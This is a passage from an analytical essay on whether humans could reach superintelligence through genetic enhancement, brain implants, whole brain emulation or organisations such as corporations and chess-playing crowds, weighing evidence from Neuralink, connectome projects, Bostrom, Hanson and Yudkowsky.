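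He lists several ways round the law. Selection pressure was limited, so evolution could remove harmful mutations only down to a certain level, and a laboratory could remove more. In his book, Bostrom calls this "spell-checking". Some old disadvantages also matter less now. A brain that burns more energy was a danger to people who often went hungry, but it hardly matters when food is plentiful. People may also want things that evolution did not favour, and accept fewer descendants in return for more intelligence. Finally, engineers can use things that evolution never had, such as metal and radio, though these don't help in designing an embryo.

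The law is weak inside the normal human range. Many people with an IQ of 150 are healthy, so the variants that produce such people cannot all do severe harm. The law is stronger further out, because there are no healthy people at 7 SD to serve as counterexamples. It also leaves open what the drawback would be. Parents could easily meet a need for more calories, but they might refuse to accept seizures or mental illness, and nobody can find out which it would be before some of the children exist.

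Even people 7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would not necessarily be superintelligent, because they would lack the time to become experts in every field. A group of them might come closer to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence than any individual could.

### The calendar

Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the high fixed cost of iterated selection could be spread over many children. A laboratory could therefore reuse a successful genome, which makes enhanced humans a little easier to copy than they first appear, although each child would still need about two decades to grow up.

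No strong method exists. Even if a safe one existed at the end of 2026, a child conceived then would turn 20 in 2047 and 25 in 2052. Benson-Tilsen's review covers methods that he considers plausibly feasible by about 2045. The first people born through them would start work as researchers around 2065 to 2070, a delay he accepts because he thinks there is probably enough time before AGI. If Visscher and colleagues' 30-year estimate for editing tens or hundreds of variants is right, a child edited in 2055 would reach working age in the late 2070s. Both dates leave out the years of animal testing that any responsible programme would need first, for which Benson-Tilsen proposes a primate research centre.

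Iterated selection can create a new generation of cells every six months, but researchers cannot learn whether a score of 10 SD really produces an exceptional mind until a child is old enough to show it. Every further round before then relies on the same untested assumption. If the first enhanced researchers began improving the method in 2065, the people they designed would join them in about 2090. Adult editing is the only genetic method that would avoid this wait, and it would add at most 45 points on an optimistic estimate.

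## Brain implants and direct links between brains

An adult can start using a brain implant within weeks of surgery, which avoids the two-decade wait for a modified embryo to grow up. It is harder to say how much intelligence implants could add.

A brain-computer interface is a device that carries signals between a brain and a computer. In the implanted kind, electrodes pick up the electrical activity of neurons. A program called a decoder, trained on recordings of that activity, infers what the person is trying to do, such as move a hand to the left or say a word. The computer then moves a cursor or produces the word. Some devices send signals to the brain by stimulating neurons with small pulses of current.

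### What implants do now

The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded in 2016. A surgical robot inserts the implant's 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French dossier drawn from the company's own publications, reports 21 participants at the end of January 2026. Several could steer a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, the range Neuralink gives for able-bodied people using a mouse. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. However, the comparison with a mouse depends on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached only about 5 to 6 bits per second with the mouse, and less than half a bit per second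 with the Brainfingers interface.

The trials have grown more slowly than Musk expected. In July 2024 he predicted a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. By November 2026 Neuralink counted "30+" patients, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The US Food and Drug Administration had just let the company start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. In March, China's regulator had already approved a different implant for sale, according to the website Live in the Future. The implant lets people with spinal cord injuries work a robotic glove by thinking about hand movements.

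Other implants decode speech. In June 2026 BrainGate, a consortium of American universities and hospitals, reported on a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He had used a speech implant at home for nearly two years, and it decoded the words he was trying to say with over 99% accuracy, according to *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* (2026), a page by Paradromics, another implant maker.

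Putting information into the brain is much further behind. Neuralink's Blindsight would turn camera images into pulses in the visual cortex, but Clubic reports that no human has received it. Older implants stimulated the retina. Zheng and Meister (2024) write in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that after decades of work all the patients remain legally blind and the main companies have gone out of business.

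More electrodes do not automatically mean faster communication. Live in the Future collected these figures, which come from different tasks and so allow only a rough comparison:

| Interface | Electrodes | Bits per second | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchron Stentrode | 12–16 | 1–2 (estimate) | People |
| BrainGate, typing | 256 | 5.8 | People |
| BrainGate, speech | 256 | 14.7 | People |
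| Paradromics Connexus | 421 | Over 200 | Sheep |
| Neuralink N1, cursor | 1,024 | 8–10 | People |

The Paradromics figure of 200 bits per second is the amount of information the device can carry, not the amount the sheep were expressing. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities that are often lumped together as "bandwidth": how many signals the hardware records, how much a decoder can extract from them, and how much the person means to express. A speech decoder, for example, has to distinguish the words a user wants to say from words she is reading silently or wants to keep private. Better hardware helps with the decoding, but the user still has to choose what to say.

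### Musk's argument for merging

Musk wants more than a medical device. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine story about Neuralink's first patient, reports that Musk believes humans and machines will become one. In a 2018 interview that Zheng and Meister quote, he said Neuralink's long-term purpose was to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He saw "a bandwidth problem" as the obstacle, because he thought communicating through one's fingers was too slow.

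The argument for linking brains to machines is roughly that machines are getting more capable, but people can exchange information with them only through hands, voices and senses, which are much slower than thought. A fast enough connection would let a person and an AI system think as one, so each improvement in the AI would also improve the person. If this worked, people would no longer have to wait for their biology to catch up. In a more modest version, implants would provide perfect recall and fast arithmetic.

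An early form of the connection exists. *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (Chip.pl, November 2026) describes a participant in Neuralink's speech trial who uses his implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Neuralink has tried this prototype with one person and has not published its speed or accuracy. It could matter a great deal to someone who cannot speak or move. But the participant is giving instructions to an assistant, which other people do by talking or typing, and neither he nor Grok thinks any better as a result.

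### Getting information in

Bostrom's first objection to implants is the risk to health. Neuralink reports no serious adverse events caused by its device, but 21 people are too few to establish that it is safe, because the true rate of such events could still be as high as 13% (at 95% confidence). The first patient's threads also pulled back from his brain after surgery, with up to 85% of them displaced in the early phase, according to a blog report on the field (McGill, 2026). Neuralink changed its methods and says that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. A paralysed person may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person has far less to gain from the operation.

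Bostrom's second objection is that people already have very good inputs. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that one human retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second, and their comprehension suffers at higher speeds. The eye could deliver text more than 200,000 times faster than anyone can take it in, so a faster input would not help a reader.

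According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom also doubted that anyone could "download" knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Xie and Alanwar describe a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people for even common nouns such as "penguin". Skills look even harder to transfer. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles and senses, and the way she corrects her mistakes.

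Brains do share some of their format, though. When English, Chinese and French speakers hear the same story, researchers can map their brain activity onto one common space of concepts. Neuralink also moved a decoder for cursor control from one participant to another with 99% of its settings unchanged, and it outperformed the second participant's existing decoder, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The 99% figure is the company's own. The result suggests that some translation between brains is possible, at least for simple movements, but this is far from transferring an understanding of chemistry.

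### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, dispute the assumption that thought is much faster than speech or typing. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, equivalent to choosing one of about a thousand possible actions each second.

Typing shows how they get the number. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second, at about five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so:

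2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers might explain this result, so they also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised strings of ones and zeros for five minutes took in about 5.

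The figure of about 10 bits per second loosely summarizes the measurements that Zheng and Meister collected, which range from about 5 to 50, with speech at 39 by one method. But Musk's argument depends on thought being thousands or millions of times faster than speech, so it would still fail if the figure were off by a factor of four or five. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could just use a telephone.

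The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. In their view, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, this control involves most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* that counting the signals people use to stand or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher" rate (Zimmer, 2024). But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection gives little support to the case for merging, since nobody expects better control of movement to lead to superintelligence.

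Angle, writing for Paradromics, a company that sells high-bandwidth implants, gives another reply in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He argues that patients want to see a face or swing a golf club, and that a stream of short text messages would be a poor substitute. He adds that a decoder needs detailed recordings even to extract a simple choice, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. Both points are good reasons to build better medical implants. But Angle concedes that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster, even though he has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

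Jiang raises a more serious difficulty. All these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies to do ordinary tasks, so they do not rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas that never leaves the brain. No one knows whether such a stream exists. The speedcubing and memory results are evidence against it, but only for tasks that researchers can score.

### Faster communication and better thinking

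The number is also of limited use to both sides of the argument, because it measures how quickly people take in or express choices, not how good the choices are or how much work went into them. Angle remarks that Hamlet spends an entire soliloquy on a decision between two options, which is one bit. A faster connection would only have let Hamlet communicate his decision sooner.

People who expect implants to produce superintelligence often confuse faster communication with better thinking. Suppose a paralysed woman has composed a 10,000-word report in her head. At 40 words a minute, she needs a little over four hours to write it down. If a speech implant let her produce 160 words a minute, a comfortable speaking rate, she would finish in about an hour. Because the report was already complete, the implant would only save her about three hours of writing it down.

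Now suppose she is playing chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so telling the computer which one she wants takes about five bits, or half a second at 10 bits per second. Choosing a good move may take her ten minutes. An instant connection would save her only that half second, and her moves would be no better. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Playing much better would require changing how she thinks about the position.

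The implant could instead connect her to a chess program that supplied the moves. She would win a lot of games, but the program would be playing the chess, and it could send her the same moves through an earpiece. The person is the slow part of such a merger, so a machine that waits for her approval at every step works at her pace. If it doesn't wait, she no longer takes part in most of the thinking.

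Someone who favours merging could answer that the connection need not pass through conscious choice. Much of the brain works in parallel and handles far more than 10 bits per second. An AI system linked to those regions might help form a person's ideas before she is aware of them, so that better moves occurred to her. Zheng and Meister's estimate does not rule this out. But programmers do not know how to write code that would process a brain's signals in a way that is useful to the brain, as Benson-Tilsen points out in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*.

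### Connecting brain tissue to brain tissue

In Benson-Tilsen's own proposal, the computer would do none of the thinking. Electrodes would read signals from neurons in one place, send them along a wire or optical fibre, and write them to neurons somewhere else. He reasons that neurons organise themselves usefully once they are connected, so nobody would have to write the missing code.

One version would link distant regions of a single brain. About half the volume of a human brain is white matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals over long distances, compared with about a tenth in rodents. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that long-range communication matters for intelligence, and he guesses that artificial links could be faster and more compact than natural fibres. Some evidence suggests that adult brains can adapt to unfamiliar inputs. Xie and Alanwar mention blind people who learned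 to see through a camera that projected its image onto the skin of their backs. But those people were recovering part of an ordinary ability through a healthy sense of touch, and nobody has shown that adding artificial links makes a healthy brain more intelligent.

He thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Both the million and the benefit are guesses. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about a thousandth of that million. McGill reports that the company plans more than 3,000 channels by 2026 and 10,000 by 2027. If it met those targets and kept growing at the same rate, it would pass a million in about 2031, though its forecasts for patient numbers are a reason for doubt. The channels would have to write signals as well as read them.

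Electrodes also damage the brain. Benson-Tilsen says current ones kill more neurons than they record, so making a million connections could kill more than a million neurons. That is only about one in 100,000 of the brain's neurons, but the losses would occur where the new links were supposed to attach. Zheng and Meister point out that a small stroke in the visual cortex can destroy part of a person's sight, because the brain has few spare neurons. Electrodes would also not reproduce the two-way feedback between naturally connected neurons, which may be important for learning.

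The other version links two people's brains. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need about a hundred times fewer connections, or roughly ten thousand, which is close to Neuralink's target for 2027. He considers it worth trying and probably feasible soon. The two people could share impressions that are hard to put into words, and would not lose time turning thoughts into sentences. But he doubts that they would become much better at the philosophical problems he wants solved. Each would also have to learn to interpret the other's signals, and a third person who joined would need surgery and have to start learning from the beginning.

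## Copying a human brain into a computer

Every implant has to work with living tissue. Whole brain emulation would do without the tissue, by copying one person's brain into software.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for this after a workshop in Oxford. It has three steps:

1. Scan the brain. This means preserving it, cutting it into very thin slices, and imaging them sharply enough to show the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another.
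2. Turn the scan into a model. Software traces every neuron through the images and estimates its type and how it affects its neighbours.
3. Run the model. A computer calculates from moment to moment how each part changes the others, and connects the result to a simulated body and surroundings.

The slicing destroys the brain, so with present methods the donor has to be dead.

Copying a brain is an attractive plan because it does not require a theory of intelligence. If programmers copied every component correctly and knew how each one responds to its neighbours, the software would behave intelligently even if they could not explain why. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that some understanding is necessary in practice, at least to decide which details to record.

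### How much detail to copy

That decision largely determines how much computing power an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum physics. At the fifth level, which they call electrophysiology, the software divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 calculations per step, with 10,000 steps per second:

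10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second

They made similar estimates for other levels. The table shows the years in which they expected a million dollars to buy enough processing power. The earlier year is based on the price trend for supercomputers and the later one on the trend for ordinary computers.

| What the software keeps track of | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year |
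|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| The firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044–2087 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

Most of the workshop's participants thought the answer lay in the middle three rows, which still span a ten-million-fold range. A billion-dollar budget would bring the dates forward by 11 to 19 years. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if a model at the level of electrophysiology is detailed enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century.

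Brain emulation assumes that the brain has some level below which the details stop mattering, much as a programmer can ignore the individual electrons in a chip. Nobody has settled whether the brain has such a level, and if it doesn't, emulation is infeasible.

### Where each step stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since the roadmap. Scanning has advanced furthest in small animals. In 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

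The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than the fly's brain, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly's. By January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of its axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain.

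The modelling step is further behind, because a scan shows which neurons connect but not how strongly one drives another. Researchers measure that by recording the activity of neurons in living animals. The most complete recordings, from larval zebrafish, cover about 80% of the neurons at once, but they take roughly one reading a second, which is far too slow to catch individual signals. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider complete recordings of a human brain permanently out of reach. To emulate one, researchers would therefore have to work out how the neurons behave from their structure, which is an unsolved problem even in small animals.

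Running the model is the most advanced step. One graphics processor (GPU) can simulate an insect's entire nervous system. A single current GPU can also perform the roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second that a simple model of a mouse brain would need, but it has several times too little memory. Lu and colleagues have run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain contains, on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Its wiring came from brain imaging too coarse to show single neurons, so it did not copy any particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning facilities, but the more basic shortage now is of data to put into the computers.

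### Why a wiring diagram is not an emulation

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986 and have since made about ten more. Yet computer models of the worm reproduce only some basic behaviours, for seconds at a time, and none of them accounts for neuropeptides, molecules that carry signals outside the synapses. Researchers have had the diagram for forty years without producing a faithful copy of the worm, so a wiring diagram of a human brain would not be enough to copy a person.

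An emulation has to produce the same behaviour as the original brain through the same internal causes, so matching outward behaviour is not enough either. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. They call such a model a simulation. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

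The best whole-brain model of a fly falls between the two. Philip Shiu's team built it in 2024 from the fly connectome. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when they reach a threshold. The team tuned only one number, the strength of a synapse, using the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis when it tastes sugar. The model's predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, matched experiments in 91% of 164 cases. That is impressive for such a simple model and shows that wiring explains a good deal. But the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the brain's chemical signalling.

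In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model was the one from 2024, and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* names Shiu as Eon's senior scientist. He also co-wrote the 2025 report, so the field's main review and its boldest claim are not fully independent.

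Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains how the simulated brain is connected to the virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, a program converts events such as dust on the antennae into currents in the matching sensory neurons. It lets the activity spread through the brain, then reads a few output neurons that control turning, forward speed and the proboscis. Vision comes from a separate model that other researchers had trained to detect motion. The brain connectome also leaves out the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move a fly's legs, so other software has to turn a command like "faster" into steps. Eon's fly shows that a connectome can steer a body, but it is still far from being a copy of a fly.

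A newer connectome covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, 2026). Hobbyists soon used it in projects to play video games, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these projects and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music, had been overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input.

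### From a fly to a person

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, and a human brain has more than 1,000 times as many as a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm. The last row of the table multiplies each brain's neuron count by $100.

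| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Image data, in terabytes | 80 | 1 million | 2–2.8 billion |
| Share of the brain mapped | All | About 0.2% | 0.00007% |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

The mouse and human cost estimates are probably too low for today's methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The researchers who reviewed the human sample spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Imaging the brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

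Costs will fall. Newer tracing software makes at most a tenth as many of the most important errors. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and an amount in the billion-dollar range. But Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years looks unrealistic. The larger mapping projects under way aim for only ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse's brain, so Eon would have to guess most of the wiring.

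The largest complete connectome grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 140,000 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, reaching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take another 19 doublings, until shortly after 2100. Two data points make a weak trend, and a large investment or better AI could shorten the wait considerably. A human connectome would still be only a wiring diagram, and researchers would then have to do the modelling.

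### Human at the start, software at the end

An emulation is hard to assign to either the human or the machine route. It counts here as part of the human route because it starts as a particular person, with that person's memories and values, and nobody designs its intelligence. Once running, though, it has the advantages of software. Its owners can copy it as quickly as a file, test a change the same day, and restore an earlier version if the change does harm. On hardware that ran it at 100 times human speed, it would do 25 years of work in three months.

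Whether an emulation should count as a human or a machine depends on the question being asked. Someone who hopes that a superintelligence will have human values has reason to call an emulation human, at least until its owners start editing it. But it should be treated as a machine when the question is how quickly it could improve or spread. Emulation would be odd evidence that people will stay ahead of machines, because it works by turning a person into a machine.

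### Hanson's case for emulations first

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that emulations could arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, and his 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes the economy that might follow. He thought ordinary AI depended on insights that nobody could schedule. Emulation needs better scanners, better models of cells and cheaper computers, and researchers can measure progress on each. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar comparison in the roadmap, which came out of a workshop Hanson took part in. They wrote that AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

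Once one emulation worked, a firm could pay to scan one skilled engineer and run a thousand copies of her without training anyone else. When the roadmap came out, Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quoted its statement that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact.

This was a reasonable bet in 2008, when AI had no method that reliably improved with more resources. It looks much worse now. Hanson's main argument for emulation was that it lets people build a mind without understanding it. Machine learning, which trains large neural networks on text, images and other data, turned out to share that advantage.

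### Why a better copy is no cleverer

Chalmers doubts that brain emulation is extendible, meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligence, because a perfect copy of an engineer is only as clever as the engineer. Simulating a brain at the chemical level would take 1,000 times as much computing power as simulating it at the electrophysiological level, but the more detailed copy would not solve any new problems if the less detailed one was already accurate.

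Running emulations faster and in greater numbers is a partial answer, but it depends on hardware that can run them quickly. At the best speed Lu's team reached, simulating an eight-hour working day would take about three weeks.

Making an individual emulation cleverer would mean changing its brain, which would be harder because its makers could have copied the brain without understanding how it works. They could try changes on copies and keep the ones that worked. This would be much faster than waiting for genetically edited children to grow up, but it would mean experimenting on what may be conscious people. Improving AI has been easier, because larger networks, more data and more computing power have usually produced more capable systems. Developers can also copy AI systems and speed them up, so emulation has no advantage over AI in either respect.

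### Whether brain science helps AI first

Bostrom objects in his 2014 book that research aimed at emulation would probably help AI builders before any emulation ran. If neuroscientists discovered the rule the cortex uses to learn, for example, a programmer could use it in an AI system without scanning a brain or getting the other details right. The 2008 roadmap itself lists AI among the fields that could use partial results.

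AI did get ahead of emulation, as Bostrom's argument predicts, but emulation research contributed little to its progress. Artificial neural networks borrowed a rough idea from the brain decades ago, that many simple units can learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Large language models were built without a map of the cortex, and they were already in wide use when the adult fly connectome appeared in 2024. Bostrom's argument may still matter if AI stops improving and its builders go back to the brain for ideas.

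So far, AI has more clearly helped brain emulation research than the reverse. In 2018, tracing one fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. Machine learning later did most of the tracing for the fly connectome, which cut the human work to 19 minutes per neuron. Better AI will probably make human brain emulation cheaper and bring it closer, but an emulation that depends on advanced AI to trace and model its neurons is unlikely to arrive before advanced AI.

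## Whether firms, states and networks are or could become superintelligent

The institutional route needs the least new science, because firms and governments already exist and do things that no individual can. Some people argue that large institutions are already superintelligent. A more cautious claim is that institutions could become superintelligent by organising themselves better.

### Corporations as intelligent agents

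A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, uses this definition in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* to argue that corporations are artificial intelligent beings that people already share the world with. A corporation has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in databases and reports, but most is in the minds and skills of its members. Kuipers puts governments, unions and churches in the same category.

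He argues that a large corporation is a different agent from even its most powerful member, since Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. A corporation can also outlive all its members, and so accumulate wealth and knowledge for longer than a person can. Its procedures make ordinary workers more effective. The staff of a hamburger restaurant probably couldn't work out from scratch how to run one, but they can follow a manual from head office, which can send the same manual to a thousand other restaurants.

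The textbook definition of an agent also covers a program that reads keystrokes and writes to a screen, so meeting it is weak evidence of intelligence. Kuipers does not claim that corporations are superintelligent. He writes that they lack imagination, the ability to picture something that does not exist yet, and that individual people are far better at innovative design.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared superintelligent AI to modern capitalism, arguing that both pursue a single goal and ignore everything else that people value. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, accepts that corporations and superintelligences are both "non-human optimizers", but it describes evolution in similar terms. Evolution has produced eyes and wings, but nobody expects it to prove a theorem, so having similar goals is not evidence of having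 similar abilities.

Some defenders of the stronger claim answer that an organisation needs only the skills its goals require, so an oil company's inability to compose music doesn't make it less intelligent. But by that standard a chess program would also be superintelligent, and Bostrom's definition excludes anything so narrow.

### What a thousand more people add

Corporations can perform intellectual tasks far beyond any one person's ability if the tasks can be split into pieces small enough for one person, according to AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI risk. One of its examples is designing every part of a smartphone.

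Suppose an insurance company has to check a million old claims for errors, and each clerk can check 100 a day. The company also has a problem that needs one good idea. Everybody proposes an idea, and the company uses the best. The quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, like IQ.

| People | Days to check the claims | Average quality of the best idea |
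|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 123.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 137.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 148.6 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 151.5 |

Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 halves the time needed to check the claims, but it improves the best idea by only about 3 points, or a fifth of an SD. If the problem required an idea 6 SD above average, 1,000 people would have about a one in a million chance of producing it, and 2,000 would have about two in a million. An even chance would take about 700 million people. AISafety.info similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, although Einstein succeeded.

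The table overstates what groups can do, because it assumes that everyone's ideas are independent and that the company can tell which is best. Colleagues with the same training tend to have the same ideas, and recognising a good idea can take nearly as much skill as having it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a strong move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. A committee of Go professionals would probably have voted that move down if one of its members had suggested it. Groups do better when an idea is easy to check, as a mathematical proof often is.

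A real company could look for the best person in the world and hire her, rather than choosing its thinkers at random. But on a problem that needs a single insight, the company would then be about as good as she is.

### Yudkowsky's case against

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky objects to calling corporations superintelligent. He accepts that they are strongly superhuman at work that can be divided well among people. For example, Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But in his other example, a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could pick its strongest player, but would probably not play far above that person's level.

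A corporation also has no basic speed advantage over its members. It can finish more work in a day than they could separately, but when each step depends on the one before, extra people have to wait. If one person needs a day to think through a claim, hiring more people won't produce an answer in a minute.

A corporation also cannot redesign the brains that do most of its thinking. It can only replace people, retrain them or move them to different departments. Yudkowsky writes that attempts at deeper improvement tend to slow the company down with bureaucracy.

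Its members also have their own aims. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because he could go to prison for it. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of a corporation having a rival's chief executive assassinated. Much of the benefit would go to people other than those who took the legal risk.

Yudkowsky adds that outsiders can see corporations' mistakes, since investors often push down a company's share price right after it does something stupid. Few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. He suspects that the results embarrass overconfident managers. He concludes that corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

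That conclusion rests on examples, and people remember corporate blunders better than sound decisions. The objections about speed and fixed brains are stronger because they also apply to well-run companies.

### Crowds at the chessboard

Chess can test whether many people can combine into one stronger player. In 1996 the grandmaster Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd that voted on its moves. Three years later Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, faced a better organised crowd. It included more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who had four young players to advise them and an online forum for discussion.

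One of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the forum's suggestions and refutations in a single tree of continuations, so that people did not repeat each other's work. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Her 10th move was new to recorded chess, and the forum later found a flaw in analysis by a group of Russian grandmasters. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

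The crowd was evidently far stronger than a typical voter, but it lost partly because it could not recognise its own best ideas. Later computer analysis showed that the position was still a draw before the crowd's 54th move. The voters followed Krush, whose move allowed Kasparov to force a win, although all three of the other advisers had suggested moves that would have held the draw. Four moves later, an email mix-up delayed her recommendation, and a weaker move won the vote by 49% to 44%.

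The crowd used chess programs, and Kasparov consulted two colleagues and read the crowd's forum, so the game was not purely one mind against many.

Later crowds have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014, but in 2025 he drew with more than 143,000 people in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). That crowd also had advisers (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*). The draw shows that a well-advised crowd can sometimes match the best individual player. A superintelligent player would beat Carlsen routinely, as ordinary chess programs can.

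### Studies of groups at work

Psychologists have looked for a general intelligence in groups, similar to what IQ tests measure in individuals. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained over 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of a group's members. Groups scored higher on it if their members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking more evenly.

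Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017 with three studies of 312 people, in which the members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. But in 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies of more than 5,000 people and again found a group factor. How members worked together predicted that factor better than their individual skills did.

Neither side's results give much support to collective superintelligence, because the studies only compare small groups with each other. A team can score highest among such groups without being far cleverer than its own best member.

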